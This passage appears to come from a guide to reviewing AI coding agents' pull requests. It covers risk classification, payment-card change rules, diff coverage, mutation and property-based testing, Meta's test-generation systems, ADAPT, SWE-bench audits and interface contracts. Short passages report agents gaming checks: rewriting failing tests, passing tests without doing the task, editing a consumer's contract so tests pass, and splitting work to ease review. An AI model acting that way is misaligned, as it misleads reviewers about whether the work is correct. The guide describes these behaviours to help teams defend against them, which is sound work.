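Automatic sorting will sometimes put a dangerous change in the routine class. Adams and colleagues give an example setting for Meta's risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, missing the other 40%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that misclassifying a change can remove the checks that would have revealed the mistake. DevToCash sensibly suggests giving the strictest treatment to changes to any service that isn't on the team's list, and letting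 a language model raise, but never lower, the risk score that fixed rules produce.

### Writing acceptance criteria that can fail

An acceptance criterion is a condition that a change must meet before the person who requested it accepts it. "Free shipping works correctly" is a useless criterion because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure. A useful criterion gives a starting situation, an action and an observable result.

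Suppose the shop's manager decides that coupons reduce the total that counts towards free shipping and that sales tax doesn't increase it. She and a programmer could then write these criteria:

| Requirement | Level | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping is free from 50 dollars | Unit (one function alone) | `shipping_fee(5000)` returns 0 and `shipping_fee(4999)` returns 500 |
| Coupons count and tax does not | Integration (several components together) | A 55-dollar basket with a 10-dollar coupon pays 5 dollars, as does a 48-dollar basket that tax raises above 50 |
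| Customers pay the fee they see | System (the whole shop) | A test order of 50 dollars shows free shipping, and the card charge and receipt agree |
| The rule is what the manager wanted | Acceptance | The manager looks at these orders and confirms the results |

Each requirement needs a check that covers the code responsible for it. No test of `shipping_fee` alone can verify the coupon rule, because the function receives only a subtotal. If the checkout code passes it the amount before the coupon, the function will return the wrong fee for that customer even though all its tests pass.

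The V-Model, a scheme from systems engineering, pairs each level of design with a level of testing. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) used it to examine whether pull requests contain the right kind of evidence. They compared 1,454 pairs of pull requests, one by an agent and one by a human, from the same project and within 90 days of each other. A language model judged whether each pull request had evidence to match its requirements, system design and interfaces. A fixed rule judged the unit level by checking the changed files and searching for related tests, so a well-written description couldn't influence the result.

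Contrary to their prediction, Dautovi and Wu found that agents left work without a matching check less often than humans did at all four levels, although the difference for interfaces was not statistically significant. At the system level, 56.8% of the relevant agent pull requests lacked a matching check, compared with 70.1% of the human ones. At the unit level, it was 42.3% compared with 48.4%.

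This is weak evidence that agents verify their work better. Agents' pull requests more often linked to an issue (29.7% against 11.6%) and more often included tests. Adjusting for these differences and for size reduced the agents' advantage in matched evidence at every level, and at the unit level it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The language model's judgments may have reflected tidy presentation.

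The instrument also failed a test set in advance. It had to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time at every level, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. Its verdict changed in 25% of comparisons between identical runs. The two human raters barely agreed with each other either (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They had to work out from each finished pull request what evidence it should have contained. Agreement might have been better if each project had written its criteria beforehand, though the study didn't test this.

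### What the payment-card rules require

Some companies are not free to choose their own minimum. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), usually because their contracts with banks and card companies require it. Under requirement 6.5.1, procedures for every change to a live system must include:

- a reason for the change and a description of it
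- a record of its effect on security
- documented approval by authorised people
- tests showing that it does not harm the system's security
- for custom software, tests against common types of attack before deployment
- procedures for dealing with failures and returning to a secure state

An assessor picks recent changes and traces each one back to its records. The requirement covers adding, removing or modifying any component of a live system, so a company can't avoid it by letting an agent run a command outside the pull-request process. Requirement 6.5.3 also calls for access controls that separate test systems from live ones. Replit and PocketOS lacked these controls.

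Requirement 6.5.4 adds that companies must separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live, although small teams may use other controls that keep people accountable. Article 17 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which Advisera reproduces, similarly requires financial firms in the European Union to ensure that those who approve a change are independent of those who request and implement it. A developer who instructs an agent and then approves its pull request would seem not to meet this requirement, even though the agent wrote all the code.

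The card standard sets a minimum for security but leaves large gaps elsewhere. Code that charges every customer 5 dollars too much could satisfy requirement 6.5.1, because the overcharge doesn't weaken security. The requirement also calls for a procedure to restore the system, but doesn't explicitly require anyone to rehearse it.

### The cost of heavy rules

Many programmers object that rules like these slow down harmless work and that people find ways around them. There is good evidence for the first complaint. *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows delivery. DORA found no evidence that such approval reduces the share of changes that fail. Delays also encourage teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. These findings come from a 2019 report based on surveys,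 so they show an association but don't prove that approval boards cause the harm.

The FCA's review raises similar doubts. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that approval boards accepted more than 90% of the major changes the regulator examined, and that some boards had never rejected one. The proposals may have been good, but a record with no rejections doesn't show that a board can detect a bad change.

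This is an argument against giving every change the same heavy treatment, which DORA lists as a common mistake. If a team reads 800 routine changes a month for ten minutes each, it spends about 133 hours, or 13,300 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. The expected loss from those changes is 1.25 dollars each, or 1,000 dollars in total. The team would do better to spend that time reviewing changes to payments. DORA recommends review by colleagues, supported by automatic tests, which is close to the treatment of ordinary changes in the table above. But its research dates from a time when colleagues had far fewer changes to read.

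Evasion is harder to prevent. A developer can split a large change into small ones, describe a payments change as cleanup or claim an emergency. An agent may also split its work because small pull requests pass more easily, even if it isn't trying to avoid review. Classifying changes by what they touch helps, because each piece of a payments change still touches payments. The team can also put all pull requests from the same task in the risk class of the riskiest one.

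DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough that emergencies don't need an exception. Automatic checks make this easier to achieve because they take minutes and run the same way at night. If a team still needs an emergency route, it should count how often people use it. A sudden rise may mean the normal process has become too slow.

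## Judging whether the tests would catch a fault

A team can require a test for every acceptance criterion and still get tests that would miss an obvious mistake. A successful CI run shows only that no test failed. The run would also succeed if the tests never ran the new code, or ran it without checking its output.

A reviewer can ask, in order, whether the change has tests, whether they run the lines that changed, whether they compare the result with the right answer, and whether they would fail if the code were wrong. Tools can easily answer the first two questions. The other two take more work, and someone has to know what the right answer is.

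### Whether the change comes with tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java projects and 4,350 in Python projects. In 4,387 of them the agent changed the software itself, and in 49.6% of these it also added or edited tests. The remaining pull requests changed only test files.

This may be no worse than ordinary practice. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) cites a count from 160 popular GitHub repositories in 2025, where on average 63% of merged pull requests that changed the software did not change the test files. The two samples cover different projects, so the comparison is rough.

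Existing tests may be enough when an agent tidies a function without altering its behaviour, but they rarely cover new behaviour. Among the Python pull requests without test changes, 40.5% added features and 30.3% fixed bugs.

Maintainers in this sample did not seem to insist on tests. They merged 77% of the pull requests that changed code but not tests, and 62% of those that changed both. The size of the pull requests probably explains much of this gap. Banik and colleagues, whose study of test files found mostly weak assertions, saw a similar pattern. Pull requests that combined several kinds of strong assertion were merged less often than those with only weak ones (59.7% against 72.6%), but they also added about four times as much code. After the researchers adjusted for size, agent, type of task and other differences, the pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion had 28% higher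 odds of being merged.

### Whether the tests run the changed lines

Diff coverage is the share of executable lines added or changed by a pull request that at least one test runs:

diff coverage = changed executable lines that a test runs ÷ all changed executable lines

Tools such as pytest-cov for Python and JaCoCo for Java record which lines run during the tests, and a script can compare that record with the diff, ignoring comments and blank lines.

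In the online shop, the old `shipping_fee` function contained a single instruction, `return 500`. The agent added two executable lines above it, `if subtotal >= 5000:` and `return 0`. A test with a 20-dollar order runs the `if` line but never reaches `return 0`, so diff coverage is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Adding an 80-dollar order raises it to 100%:

```python
def test_shipping_fee():
    assert shipping_fee(8000) == 0
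    assert shipping_fee(2000) == 500
```

These two orders also achieve full branch coverage, a stricter measure that requires the tests to try every outcome of each decision. The condition is true for the 80-dollar order and false for the 20-dollar one.

Yet both assertions also pass on the faulty version with `>`, and coverage is still 100%. A coverage report would list no unexecuted line or branch, so it would not prompt anyone to add the missing test at exactly 50 dollars.

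Low diff coverage is therefore more informative than high diff coverage, because tests cannot find a fault in a line they never run but may miss one in a line they do run.

The measure also misses anything the agent left out or removed. If the agent forgets the coupon rule, there are no coupon lines to cover, and the score can still be 100%. If it deletes a line that rejected negative amounts, the new version has no such line for a test to run. Only a comparison with the acceptance criteria would reveal the forgotten rule.

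Dipongkor and colleagues measured diff coverage on merged pull requests, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. For each, they ran the project's whole test suite and recorded which of the agent's lines it executed. Where the agent had changed tests, they removed those changes and ran the suite again to measure how much the older tests covered on their own.

The older tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. When such a project's existing tests pass, that is good evidence that the change didn't break the behaviour they check, but almost no evidence about whether the new code works.

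The agents' own tests helped less often than one might expect:

| Merged pull requests in which the agent changed code and tests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Number measured | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage from older tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with the agent's tests as well | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 42.2% of the Java pull requests without a gain, the older tests already covered every changed line, so the lack of a gain was harmless. In the rest, agents deleted 82 tests and added only 31. In Python, 74.8% of the pull requests without a gain did contain new tests, but those tests did not reach any changed lines that the older ones had missed. Dipongkor and colleagues could not determine why. Some tests may have replaced the real code with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, and so exercised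 only the mock.

Coverage was weakest in error handling, the code that runs when something goes wrong, such as a payment service not responding. The tests missed 81.0% of the lines inside Python's error-handling blocks and 86.0% in Java's, though the Java figure rests on only 43 lines. Testing this code requires simulating a failure, which takes more effort than testing a normal order. Reviewers should check error handling early, because the untested lines may first run when customers are using the software, probably during an outage.

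The results come only from projects the researchers could build and run, which were 10 Java repositories and 34 Python ones. The Java projects were much smaller than usual for the dataset. The pull requests come from a collection that ends in mid-2025 and is also the source of many earlier figures.

### Whether the tests check the right result

The following test achieves full diff coverage of the shipping rule:

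```python
def test_shipping_fee():
    shipping_fee(8000)
    shipping_fee(2000)
```

It has no assertion, so it would pass if the function charged 900 dollars for shipping. It can fail only if the function crashes.

Banik and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a weak correlation between coverage and a test suite's ability to find faults. One of those studies found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code that tests ran and the share whose results they checked.

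In their study of agents' test files, Banik and colleagues sorted each change by the strongest check it added. They counted five categories as weak:

- no assertion at all
- a check only that a result exists
- a true-or-false check that compares no value
- a check only that the code called some other function
- a comparison only with a stored copy of earlier output

Strong checks compared the result with an expected value, tested for a particular error, type or content, or combined several of these. The five weak categories make up the 80.2% mentioned earlier. Counting the checks on function calls and stored output as strong would change that share by less than one percentage point.

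A program sorted the changes by searching for text patterns, such as the assertion commands of common testing tools. On a sample of 384 changes, it chose the same category as human readers 86.7% of the time. It misses good assertions in unchanged lines, and it also counts a test as weak if the test is meant to fail by crashing.

The search can't determine whether an expected value is correct. It would count `assert shipping_fee(5000) == 500` as a strong check, even though 500 is only what the faulty version returns.

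The remedy is to take expected values from the request instead of from the program's output. The shop's manager has already decided that an order of exactly 50 dollars ships free, so a reviewer can check each expected value against the manager's criteria. A team can also have a separate agent session write the tests from the request without seeing the new code. That session can't copy expected values directly from the code, but two sessions of the same model may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

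Asking for better tests may help a little. Banik and colleagues found strong checks in only about a quarter (24.9%) of test changes from tasks about testing, compared with 18.2% of those that accompanied new features and 25.6% of those that accompanied bug fixes.

### Whether the tests fail when the code is wrong

The most direct way to find out whether tests detect faults is to introduce faults deliberately, which is called mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to the code to create a faulty version, called a mutant, then runs the tests and records whether any of them fails. It then restores the code and tries another change. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026), an astronomer, recommends the method for cases where one agent writes both the code and the tests, then judges whether the tests are good enough. He names two free Python tools for it,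 mutmut and cosmic-ray.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect:

mutation score = mutants that make at least one test fail ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant is written differently but behaves exactly as the original does, so no correct test could detect it. Seven mutants of the correct shipping function show how the score works:

| Deliberate change | Order that exposes it |
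|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | 80 dollars |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 80 dollars |
| `return 500` becomes `return 501` | 20 dollars |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 50 dollars |
| `5000` becomes `5001` | 50 dollars |
| `5000` becomes `4999` | 49.99 dollars |
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 4999` | None, because amounts are in whole cents |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original code, so only the other six count toward the score. The tests with orders of 80 and 20 dollars detect three of them, for a score of 50%, even though their coverage is 100%. Adding a 50-dollar order raises the score to 83%, and adding one of 49.99 dollars raises it to 100%. The test without assertions would score zero, because none of these mutants makes the function crash.

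The undetected mutants are usually more useful than the score. If a report shows that changing 5000 to 4999 made no test fail, a programmer knows which test to add. An agent can use the same report to improve its tests before a person looks at them. The reviewer then needs to check that the agent didn't just copy the function's output into the tests as the expected result.

A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the code is right. Suppose shipping should be free from 50 dollars, but the agent's function checks for `> 5000` cents. Its tests expect a 5-dollar fee at 20 and 50 dollars, and free shipping at 50.01 and 80 dollars. Those tests would detect every corresponding mutant of the faulty function, including the one that corrects it by changing `>` to `>=`. The score would be 100% even though the function wrongly charges for shipping on 50-dollar baskets.

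### Testing a rule instead of single examples

Property-based testing can find unusual inputs that nobody thought to list. The programmer states a rule that should hold for a whole range of inputs, and a tool generates many of them to look for an exception. With Hypothesis, a free Python library, the free-shipping rule could look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given
from hypothesis.strategies import integers

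@given(integers(min_value=5000))
def test_free_from_fifty_dollars(subtotal):
    assert shipping_fee(subtotal) == 0
```

The tool tries amounts of 50 dollars and above. If it finds one that breaks the rule, it searches for a simpler failing example and reports it. For the version with `> 5000`, it would report 5000, which shows the programmer where the fault is.

A homemade test that drew 100 random amounts between 0 and 100 dollars would have only about a 1% chance of including exactly 50. The version above is much more likely to try 50 dollars because it is the lower end of the range, a value such tools typically try early.

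The choice of rule matters even more. The rule "a larger order is never charged more for shipping" is true of the correct function, but it is also true of the version that wrongly charges 50-dollar orders, so a million generated inputs would not expose that fault. A team can use mutation testing to check whether a proposed rule can detect any faults.

The method is especially useful for behaviour that should stay the same. A test can generate orders below 50 dollars and require the old and new functions to return the same fee for each. The test needs no list of expected values because the old function supplies them, but it will miss any bug carried over from the old function to the new one.

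Neither Dipongkor and colleagues nor Banik and colleagues counted property-based tests separately, so their results don't show how often or how well agents write them.

### Writing tests from deliberate faults

Meta has used mutation testing to produce new tests as well as to grade old ones. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which they applied to code for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other products in late 2024. They concentrated on privacy. ACH works as follows:

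1. Engineers supply a description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy fault.
2. A language model writes a version of some existing code with a similar fault in it.
3. ACH keeps the faulty version only if it builds and passes all existing tests, which means that the project currently has no defence against that fault.
4. A language model tries to discard equivalent mutants.
5. A language model writes a test, and ACH confirms that it passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.
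6. An engineer reviews the test.

From 10,795 classes (units of code), ACH produced 4,660 mutants that it classified as real faults, and 571 tests that detected faults no existing test could. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage because they ran lines that other tests already ran, but with different data or better checks. A team that accepted only tests that raise coverage would have rejected nearly half of the 571.

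Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, but acceptance is a loose measure of quality. WhatsApp's engineers accepted about 55% and Messenger's about 90%, and Foster and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects the two teams' habits. The engineers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, but accepted many others because they covered awkward cases.

People examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent, meaning they behaved exactly as the original code did. In many of these, the language model had only added a comment saying there was a bug, without changing the code. The model used to detect equivalent mutants caught only 47% of them at first. Once ACH automatically removed added comments and exact copies, the combined process caught 96%. ACH never shows engineers equivalent mutants, so the ones it misses waste only computing time.

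All 571 tests had to pass on the existing code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls such tests hardening tests, because they protect current behaviour against later changes. If they are generated after an agent has finished its work, they will protect the agent's mistakes too. A test can reveal a fault in the agent's change only by failing on the changed code.

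### Writing tests that should fail on a faulty change

Meta built a second system for that purpose. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it generates tests after a programmer submits a change and looks for any that pass on the old version but fail on the new one. Its more successful method begins with the purpose of the change:

1. A language model infers what the programmer intended from the code, the title and the summary.
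2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. It creates mutants of the old version that contain these mistakes.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutants.
5. The system runs those tests on the submitted change and keeps the ones that fail.

This method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the changes tested. A simpler method, which treats the whole change as a mutant and doesn't infer its purpose, did so for 4.0%. Generators that weren't given the change did so for 1.6% to 3.6%.

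Most of these failures were false alarms, like the one from the shop's outdated test, which still requires a shipping charge on a 60-dollar order. The Meta researchers also found tests that failed because a mock was wrong, the test required data in a particular order, or the test system had broken down.

Language models and fixed rules ranked the failures, which cut human review work by about 70%. The language models were right in over 98% of the cases they confidently marked as false alarms. But as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all the failures were false alarms, so a program that dismissed every failure would also score well.

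After this filtering and a check by hand, the researchers contacted engineers about 41 changes. The engineers confirmed eight real faults, and Meta judged that four of these would have caused serious failures in production. About four in five alerts were therefore still false. For each alert, the researchers described the changed behaviour and asked whether it was intended, which engineers could answer within a few minutes without studying a test. If each of the 33 unconfirmed alerts took five minutes, the engineers spent less than three hours on them in total. That excludes the researchers' own time, which was probably much greater.

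The eight confirmed faults show that the system can find bugs before release. Becker and colleagues don't report how many faulty changes it missed, so a change that triggers no alert may still be faulty. The system checks whether a change has broken old behaviour, so it misses the fault in the shipping rule, where the intended new behaviour never worked. Because the old function and the faulty new one both charge 5 dollars on a 50-dollar order, no test at that amount can pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

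Timing is another difficulty. Harman and colleagues estimate that a generator usually has about eight hours before the first human reviewer responds to a pull request, and Meta ran its system overnight. But Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests often merge within an hour, so a slow generator is of little use unless the team delays merging until it finishes.

### Fail-to-pass tests

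A fail-to-pass test fails on the code before the change and passes afterwards. This shows that the test result depends on the change, which a pass on the new code alone would not show. In the shop, `assert shipping_fee(8000) == 0` fails on the old function and passes on the new one. The assertion about the 20-dollar order passes on both. It is still worth keeping because it checks that the shipping fee for small orders hasn't changed, but it provides no evidence that the agent added free shipping.

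For a bug fix, the usual procedure is to write the test first, watch it fail and then let the agent repair the code. A reviewer can also do this check afterwards by running the new tests against the old version. The reason they fail matters, because a test that calls a newly created function will fail on the old version, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test asserts nothing.

ADAPT automates the procedure for finished pull requests. An agent reads the change and writes tests, and a separate tool runs each test on the old and new code. If a test fails on the new code, the tool reports that the expected result is probably wrong. If it passes on both, the tool reports that the test is too general. Once at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, the tool also lists the changed lines that the successful tests haven't run, and the agent tries to reach them.

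Haratian and colleagues tried ADAPT on 426 pull requests from 12 Python projects. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it produced at least one fail-to-pass test for 62.0% of them, compared with 35.4% for BLAST, an earlier system, using the same model. With the newer GPT-5 mini, ADAPT reached 89.9%. The tool's feedback seems to have mattered, since only about 15% of the tests that agents submitted to it met the requirement. But every run included the tool, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the agents would have done without it.

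Four people rated 70 of the tests written with GPT-5 mini and gave them an average of 4.54 out of 5 for checking behaviour that mattered. The raters judged that the generated tests covered something the developers' tests had missed in 64% of cases, and that the developers' tests covered something the generated tests had missed in 78%. Generated tests would therefore work better as an addition to developers' tests than as a replacement.

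ADAPT treats the new code as the correct description of the software's behavior. That was reasonable in the experiment, because all 426 changes were repairs that the projects had accepted. On an agent's unreviewed change, however, it can confirm a mistake. If the agent had wrongly set the free-shipping limit at 40 dollars, the test `assert shipping_fee(4500) == 0` would fail on the old version and pass on the new one, although a 45-dollar order should be charged for shipping. Haratian and colleagues state that the method measures sensitivity to a change, not whether the change is correct.

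### When the tests reject correct code

Strict tests can also reject correct code. The best evidence of this comes from benchmarks, which give a model a programming task and use hidden tests to decide whether it succeeded. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks, each based on a real issue in a Python project. Its tests came from the pull requests that originally resolved the issues, and software engineers reviewed the tasks before OpenAI published the collection in 2024. Haratian and colleagues took their 426 pull requests from this collection.

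OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

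In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One task was to make a tool called pyreverse show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer had created, so a correct solution that used any other name failed before the tests checked any diagrams.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. One task came from a pull request that had fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

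OpenAI then examined SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task identified 249.

This audit found that some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. This difference matters for a team that asks an agent whether its tests are thorough enough. Tests may also miss qualities that a project's maintainers care about, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers judge code that had passed its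 tests.

OpenAI has a stake in these findings, because tests that reject correct code lower its models' scores. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and it also reported overly lenient tests, which raise scores. The percentages don't apply directly to a company's own tests, because the benchmarks run old tests on new solutions that the original programmer never saw, while most teams write or update tests together with the code.

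The same mistake can still occur in ordinary work. Suppose one of the shop's tests requires `shipping_fee` to call the helper function `is_free`. If an agent later writes a simpler version without the helper, the test will fail even though every customer still pays the right fee. Tests that check fees, card charges and receipts are less fragile because they leave the programmer free to choose how the code works.

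An agent that meets a wrong test may wrongly change correct code to make the test pass, or it may rewrite the test. Either can look like progress in a report that shows only passes and failures. When a test fails, someone should compare it with the acceptance criterion before deciding whether to edit the test or the code. If no criterion supports the test, the person who requested the change may have to decide. Agents can also pass tests without doing the task, and some tests fail at random, so a gate that depends on test results can let bad code through or block good code.

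### What each measure supports and what it costs

| Measure | What a good result supports | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests changed with the code | Someone edited the test files | Whether the tests concern this change | Almost nothing |
| Diff coverage | Tests ran the changed lines | Wrong results, forgotten rules and deleted lines | One slower test run |
| Search for assertions | The tests contain comparisons | Whether the expected values are right | Seconds of computing |
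| Property-based tests | A stated rule held for every input tried | Other inputs, and whether the rule is right | Time to formulate the rule |
| Mutation score | The tests notice small faults in this code | Whether the code does what the requester wanted | Repeated test runs |
| Fail-to-pass test | The test responds to this change | Whether the new behaviour is right | A run on each version |
| Search for broken old behaviour, as at Meta | An alert may reveal an unintended effect | Faults in new behaviour, and faults that trigger no alert | Many generated tests, and time for false alarms |

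Mutation testing can be slow because every mutant needs its own test run. If a project's tests take three minutes, 200 mutants take ten hours. Mutating only the changed lines makes the method practical for many pull requests. The six useful mutants of the shipping function would take 18 minutes, or a few seconds if the tool ran only that function's tests.

Generating tests is now fairly cheap. With GPT-5 mini, ADAPT cost about 4 cents and took just over three minutes per pull request on the 426 changes. Haratian and colleagues also ran it on 137 changes to three large scientific projects, where it cost about 15 cents and took 17 minutes per change. Its tests for those projects ran every changed line in 83.9% of cases.

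At these prices, a team can afford diff coverage and a fail-to-pass test for every ordinary change. Mutation testing makes more sense for serious changes, such as the payments change with an expected loss of 3,200 dollars. Even if an engineer spends two hours studying the undetected mutants, at 100 dollars an hour, mutation testing only has to reduce that loss by about 6% to pay for itself.

These costs don't include the time to decide what the right results are. For free shipping, the manager can decide the important cases in a few minutes. For a change to sales tax, an accountant may need several days to work out the expected amounts. A test generator that copies those amounts from the new code doesn't replace that work.

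## Checking that interfaces still keep their promises

An online shop's web service reports order totals in dollars. A program at the warehouse, which another company wrote and keeps in another repository, reads those totals. The shop asks an agent to remove rounding errors, and the agent switches the totals to cents. It updates the shop's own pages and their tests, and CI passes. That night, the warehouse program reads the total of a 55-dollar order as 5,500 dollars and prints that value on a customs form.

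High diff coverage and a perfect mutation score would not have prevented this, because the shop's tests never run the warehouse's program.

An interface is the part of a component that other software uses, such as a function's inputs and result, or the messages that a web service accepts and sends. A change is breaking if software that used the old interface correctly stops working. A programmer at a shop might remember that a warehouse's software reads a particular field in the shop's messages. An agent can find every use of that field in its own repository, but it usually can't search another company's code, so somebody has to write down what outside programs rely on.

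### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed a way of writing this down in the 1980s, which he called design by contract. A contract has three parts:

- A precondition is what the caller must ensure. For `shipping_fee`, the subtotal must be a whole number of cents and not negative.
- A postcondition is what the function guarantees in return. The fee is 0 from 5,000 cents and 500 below that.
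- An invariant is a fact about the data that every operation must preserve. For example, a basket's subtotal always equals the prices of its items minus any coupons.

A new version can safely replace an old one if it accepts every input the old version accepted and keeps the old version's guarantees for those inputs. In logical terms, the old precondition must imply the new one, and for every input the old version accepted, the new postcondition must imply the old one.

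Suppose an agent's new version of `shipping_fee` rejects a subtotal of zero. The function now requires more of its input, so customers who pay for a whole basket with a coupon can no longer check out. Suppose another version returns no fee for orders above $10,000 because staff quote freight for those by hand. That version guarantees less, and the checkout code crashes when it tries to add the missing fee to the total. A version that also accepted the subtotal as text would require less than the original, so it would harm nobody.

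By this rule, free shipping is itself a breaking change if the old contract guaranteed a fee of exactly 500 cents. An old version of the mobile app that always displays 5 dollars relies on that guarantee. If the contract guaranteed only a non-negative fee, the change is compatible and the app's programmers were wrong to assume more. The team has to decide how much the contract guarantees, which is much easier before other people have written programs that use the interface.

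### Four edits to one web interface

Suppose a program places an order by sending the shop's service this message:

```json
{"items": [{"product": "mug", "quantity": 5}], "postcode": "60614"}
```

The service replies:

```json
{"order": 1042, "total": 55, "status": "paid"}
```

Three kinds of check can compare a new version of the service with the old one. A schema comparison lists the differences between the old and new schemas and flags those that could break a program that uses the service. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and which are required. A consumer-driven contract test takes requests that the programs using the service have recorded and sends them to the new version. A behavioural test carries out a whole task, such as placing an order and reading the customs form, and checks the result.

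| Edit | Schema comparison | Consumer-driven contract test | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests may include a `gift_note` | Reports a compatible addition | Passes, correctly | Not needed for compatibility |
| Requests must include a `phone` number | Flags a breaking change | Fails if a recorded request has no phone number | Also fails, but later and at greater cost |
| `total` changes from dollars to cents | Finds nothing, because both are numbers | Fails only if the contract fixes the exact amount | Fails if it checks the amount on the customs form |
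| `status` can now be `held` | Flags it only if the schema lists the permitted values | Passes, because no recording contains `held` | Fails if it gives the warehouse program a held order |

The same change to an interface can have different effects in requests and replies. Requiring a phone number in requests can break existing callers, because every caller must now send one. Guaranteeing a phone number in every reply is harmless, because callers can still rely on everything they received before. Adding a new field to a reply is usually safe too, but a program that rejects fields it doesn't recognise would stop working.

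The risk of the new status is easy to underestimate because it looks like an addition. Suppose the warehouse packs every order whose status isn't `shipped`. If the shop starts marking suspicious orders as `held` while it checks for fraud, the warehouse will pack and send them. To find this fault before release, someone has to run the warehouse's program with a held order, or at least ask its programmers how it handles an unknown status.

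To change the units safely, the agent could have added a field called `total_cents` and left `total` unchanged. The shop could then move each outside program to the new field and remove the old one once nothing reads it. A schema comparison would flag the removal. Database changes need similar care because two versions of a program may use the same data during a release or a rollback.

### Recording and replaying a consumer's contract

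In a consumer-driven contract, the team that uses a service decides what the contract covers. Pact is a widely used free tool for this. With the warehouse as the consumer and the shop as the provider, the process works as follows:

1. A programmer at the warehouse writes a test that lists a request, such as "fetch order 1042", and the parts of the reply that the warehouse needs.
2. The tool starts a stand-in for the shop's service, which returns exactly that reply. The test runs the warehouse's real code against the stand-in.
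3. If the code sends the right request and handles the reply, the tool saves the request and reply in a contract file.
4. The warehouse publishes the file where the shop's CI can fetch it, marked with the version of the warehouse program that uses it.
5. When an agent changes the shop's service, CI creates a paid order numbered 1042, sends the recorded request to the new version and compares the reply with the contract.
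6. If a needed field is missing or has the wrong type, CI names the consumer that would break.

The evidence comes from replaying the same request against the real service. The stand-in alone would prove little, because it returns whatever the warehouse's programmer typed.

Contract tests usually compare types instead of exact values, so that a test doesn't fail just because a price changed. As a result, they tend to miss a switch from dollars to cents. For money fields, programmers can make the test require an exact value. For example, an order for five 11-dollar mugs must have a total of 55.

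The method covers only consumers that have published a contract. It suits a company whose teams know each other, but it can't protect the unknown users of a public interface. The consumer also has to control the contract file, because an agent that can edit both the service and the warehouse's contract can make the test pass by changing the requirements listed in the contract.

### Version numbers and undocumented behaviour

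Maintainers of public software can't ask every user for a contract, so many use semantic versioning to signal compatibility. A version number has three parts, as in 2.4.1. A compatible bug fix raises the last part, to 2.4.2, a compatible addition raises the middle part, to 2.5.0, and a breaking change raises the first, to 3.0.0. Versions below 1.0.0 carry no promise of stability.

Many projects automatically install new versions unless the first part of the version number has changed, so a wrong number can spread a breaking change quickly. The author of a change chooses the number, and an agent that hasn't noticed that its change is breaking will choose the wrong one. A team can catch some of these mistakes by having CI compare the old and new schemas and reject any version number that is too low for the differences it finds.

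Behaviour that no schema or document mentions is harder to check. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours, which programmers call Hyrum's law. Suppose the shop's service has always listed the newest orders first, although this isn't documented. Someone will have written a program that treats the first entry as the latest order. If an agent speeds up the query in a way that changes the sequence, that program will break even though the service still does everything its documentation promises.

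Teams cannot preserve all observable behaviour, since even a faster reply is an observable change. But they can compare the old and new versions on a sample of real requests and decide which differences users might care about. This is laborious for a small change, but worthwhile when an agent replaces a component that many programs use.

### CrowdStrike's missing field

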